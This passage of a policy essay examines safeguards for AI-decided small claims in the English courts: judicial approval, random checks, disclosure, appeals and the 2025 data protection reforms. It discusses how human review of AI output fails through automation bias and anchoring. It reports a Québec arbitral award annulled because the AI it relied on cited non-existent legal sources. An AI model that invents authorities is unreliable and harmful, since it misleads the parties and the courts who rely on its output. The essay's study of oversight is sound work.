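Vos himself identified the main weakness of having judges approve machine decisions. He said in Sydney that if a judge is presented with 1,000 decisions, pressure of time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval" of what the machine recommends. He was thinking of Chinese criminal sentencing as well as American arbitration. He said the problem he found most difficult was distinguishing machine-made decisions from machine-assisted ones.

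The table shows what different review times would mean. The figures are illustrative and assume that a judge can review files for six hours a day, 210 days a year, that a small claims file has 30 pages which take two minutes each to read, and that a hearing with judgment takes an hour and a half. The last column applies each of these times to 40,000 claims, slightly more than the number of small claims trials in a year.

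| Time per claim | What the judge can do | 1,000 claims | Full-time judges for 40,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Read the result and sign | 3 days | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | Read a short draft judgment | 14 days | 2.6 |
| 15 minutes | Read the draft and look at a few documents | 42 days | 8 |
| 1 hour | Read the whole file | 167 days | 32 |
| 2.5 hours | Read the file, hold a hearing and decide | 417 days | 79 |

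AI decisions are attractive mostly because of the savings in the top rows. At five minutes a claim, fewer than three judges could approve every small claim in the country, but they would see only the AI's account of each dispute. Under their current guidance, judges should always read the underlying documents. On these assumptions, that would take an hour a claim, which is still less than half the time an ordinary case takes.

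However, that saving comes from dropping the hearing, which the small claims rules already allow if both parties agree. A judge who has read the whole file could then decide the claim without AI. The AI would save the judge only the work of writing reasons, which is useful but much less than Vos has in mind.

Judges could instead check a random sample of claims thoroughly. Spending an hour on each of 50 claims takes 50 hours, the same as spending three minutes on each of 1,000. If the AI got 50 of the 1,000 wrong, the sample would contain two or three of those errors on average. Judges who skimmed all 1,000 would correct five if they noticed only one error in ten. The sample would, however, let the court estimate how often the AI goes wrong. An estimate from 50 claims would be rough, with a margin of about six percentage points either way, so the court would have to keep sampling for months.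 No human would review the claims outside the sample.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The table is based on the assumption that a judge with enough time would notice errors. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this, though few involve judges.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually warned them of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who had it noticed about 59% of the problems, while those without a computer noticed 97% of the same problems. When it gave a wrong instruction to act, students followed it in roughly two cases out of three, even though the gauges showed it was wrong. The students were not experts and the task was dull, but reviewing many similar parking claims is dull too.

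Human review may get worse as AI gets better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one, because they put in less effort. If judges behave the same way, the reliable AI that Vos hopes for would weaken the human supervision he wants. An excellent AI with an inattentive supervisor may still make fewer mistakes than a poor AI with an alert one, but the inattentive supervisor would add little.

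Experiments with public officials are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants showed no sign of following advice more closely when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. The civil servants answered soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

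Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a real court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* analysed 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge received a computer's risk assessment before deciding on release. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. However, it contained only a short set of scores and a recommendation, without pages of fluent reasons, and the judge still had to deal with every defendant.

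A number can influence judges even when nobody presents it as the right award. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave American federal magistrate judges a description of a man whom a truck had badly injured and asked what damages they would award. Some first had to rule on a hopeless application made on the ground that the claim was worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 the others awarded. An AI's proposed £500 deduction in the whiplash claim would come with an argument for it, so a judge who saw it before forming a view would probably settle on a similar figure.

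One remedy is to make the judge decide before seeing the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simply adding explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The objection for a court is that a judge who decides every claim first saves no time.

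HMCTS could at least measure how well judges check drafts by putting deliberately wrong ones among those awaiting approval, removing them before they are issued, and publishing the share that judges caught. Airport security systems do something similar, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray queue to see whether staff spot them.

### Disclosure

Briggs has called for complete transparency about AI but did not settle what a rule should require. He asked whether judges who routinely use AI to draft judgments must disclose it, and whether judges should be able to ask AI for a first draft or only to check a draft they wrote themselves.

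In the joiner's claim, the district judge might say at the end of the hearing that an AI had summarised the papers and proposed taking £800 off the price, and that the judge had decided on £600, which would be useful for both sides to know. But a general duty would most likely lead judges to use a standard sentence, such as "AI tools assisted in the preparation of this judgment", from which the parties would learn nothing. Judges might also be reluctant to say more, because in the British experiments on tribunals people thought worse of the process when AI had summarised the papers.

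Disclosure matters because reliance on AI is otherwise hard to detect. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The arbitrator had cited non-existent legal sources that were central to his reasoning (BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026). The court found that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this is apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

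The arbitrator had signed the award, so human approval had failed, and the failure came to light only because the sources were fake. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such a failure without so obvious an error. As AI models stop inventing cases, the easiest way to tell that nobody checked will disappear.

Brazil has a partial answer, which Briggs described without endorsing. Under rules of March 2025, judges there can choose whether to mention AI in their decisions, but the court's own system must automatically record that they used it. Judges must also take training before using AI. Such a record does not depend on a judge's candour, and it could include how long the judge had the draft open and how much of it changed. If only the court can see the record, it helps administrators but not the parties. A rule could let the parties see it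 once one of them applied to appeal. Some judges would object that this exposes their private deliberations, and a judge who knew that the software was timing them might leave the draft open without reading it.

### Appeal to a human judge

In Durham, Vos said that a quick AI award of compensation for an injury would "surely be even more attractive" with an appeal to a human judge. In his later Sydney lecture, he left open whether every case should keep such an appeal.

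If Parliament applied the existing rules, the café owner would normally have 21 days to appeal. He would need permission, and he would pay a fee of more than £100 unless his income was low enough for help with it. The appeal judge could rehear the case if justice required it, but rehearings are the exception, so a complaint that the AI had believed the wrong person would probably fail.

A right to a full rehearing would solve this, and Briggs's 2016 plan for case officers gave parties something close to it. The difficulty is that many people might use it. If an AI decided 40,000 small claims a year and 10% of losers asked for a rehearing, judges would hold 4,000. At 60% they would hold 24,000, and the AI would have removed only 40% of their hearings. Defendants who owed the money would have a good reason to ask, because each request would postpone payment by months.

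Some American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They send smaller civil claims to an arbitrator whose decision does not bind anyone who asks for a new trial, and in some places a party who does no better at the trial has to pay costs. A county court could charge a modest penalty in the same way, or require the loser to pay the AI's award into court before a review. Either measure would deter people who only wanted delay, but it would also deter people with a good case and no savings, who most need a review.

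Official statistics on disability benefits suggest that many mistakes go uncorrected when people have to exercise a right of review themselves. Claimants appeal against fewer than one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. Tribunals find for the claimant in more than half of the appeals they hear. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the decisions that aren't appealed are probably wrong less often. Still, it is unlikely that almost all the mistakes are among the few decisions that reach a tribunal. Claimants also have to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and many give up at that stage. Anyone who loses a case decided by AI should therefore be able to get a rehearing with one click, without giving legal grounds.

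### The 2025 change to data protection law

The UK already has a law about human review of automated decisions, and Parliament relaxed it in 2025. Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, an organisation could take a significant decision about someone by purely automated means only in limited situations. It had to have the person's explicit consent, need the decision for a contract with them, or have specific legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a general permission subject to safeguards. The organisation must:

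- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

The change took effect in February 2026. Vos was still quoting the older wording that August, which remains the law in the EU.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than whether someone signed the decision, and a person who approved 1,000 decisions in an afternoon should not count as meaningfully involved. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could lower the standard. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the old wording strictly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. British courts may consider that judgment but do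 not have to follow it.

Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information, including health data. To use AI to make decisions based on such data, an organisation generally needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. Injury damages, Vos's favourite example of a decision suitable for machines, depend on medical reports, so the stricter rules cover them.

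The new safeguards do not specify how senior the person who intervenes must be, or whether that person must reconsider the case from scratch. If a parking company used an AI to reject a driver's complaint, an employee with real power to change the decision could meet the duty by reading the complaint and agreeing with the AI.

Data protection law also treats courts differently when they act judicially. The regulator cannot supervise that work, and some individual rights, such as the right to see one's data, do not apply to it. These four safeguards are therefore more likely to matter for the mediation and advice services in the Digital Justice System than for an AI that gave judgments in the County Court. Parliament would have to provide for review of those judgments in the Act that authorised them.

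### Principles from commercial judges

Judges are also trying to agree on limits across countries. In August 2026 the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, which brings together courts that hear business disputes, was drafting principles on using AI to make decisions or assist with them. Vos said that month that the principles would cover commercial cases and arbitration, and that the aim was broad consensus on what is acceptable.

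The Forum's countries may agree more easily on disclosure than on approval, because some already encourage judges to take advice from AI and others are wary of it. The principles would not bind a court in England and Wales unless its own rule-makers adopted them. They might also fit the joiner's claim badly, because a litigant in person would have to accept or refuse whatever form the court's website offered, whereas companies with lawyers on both sides can bargain over how an AI will decide their dispute.

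### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | When it operates | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Before the AI decides | Both parties agree | A long wait for a judge puts pressure on people to accept |
| Decisions reserved for humans | When the court allocates the claim | The type of case or what the parties could lose | An AI's finding on a debt can settle much of a later eviction case |
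| Human approval | After the AI's draft, before the court issues it | Automatic in every case | The reviewer has too little time and tends to agree |
| Random checks | Before or after the decision | Chance | Most losing parties get no human check |
| Disclosure | With the decision | Automatic, or a duty on the judge | Stock wording, unless software records what the judge did |
| Ordinary appeal | After the decision | The loser applies, pays and gets permission | The appeal judge rarely reopens the facts |
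| Full rehearing | After the decision | The loser asks | It rewards delay and can use up the time the AI saved |
| Data protection rights | After the decision | The person affected asks | The law does not specify who must review or how, and the regulator cannot supervise judicial work |
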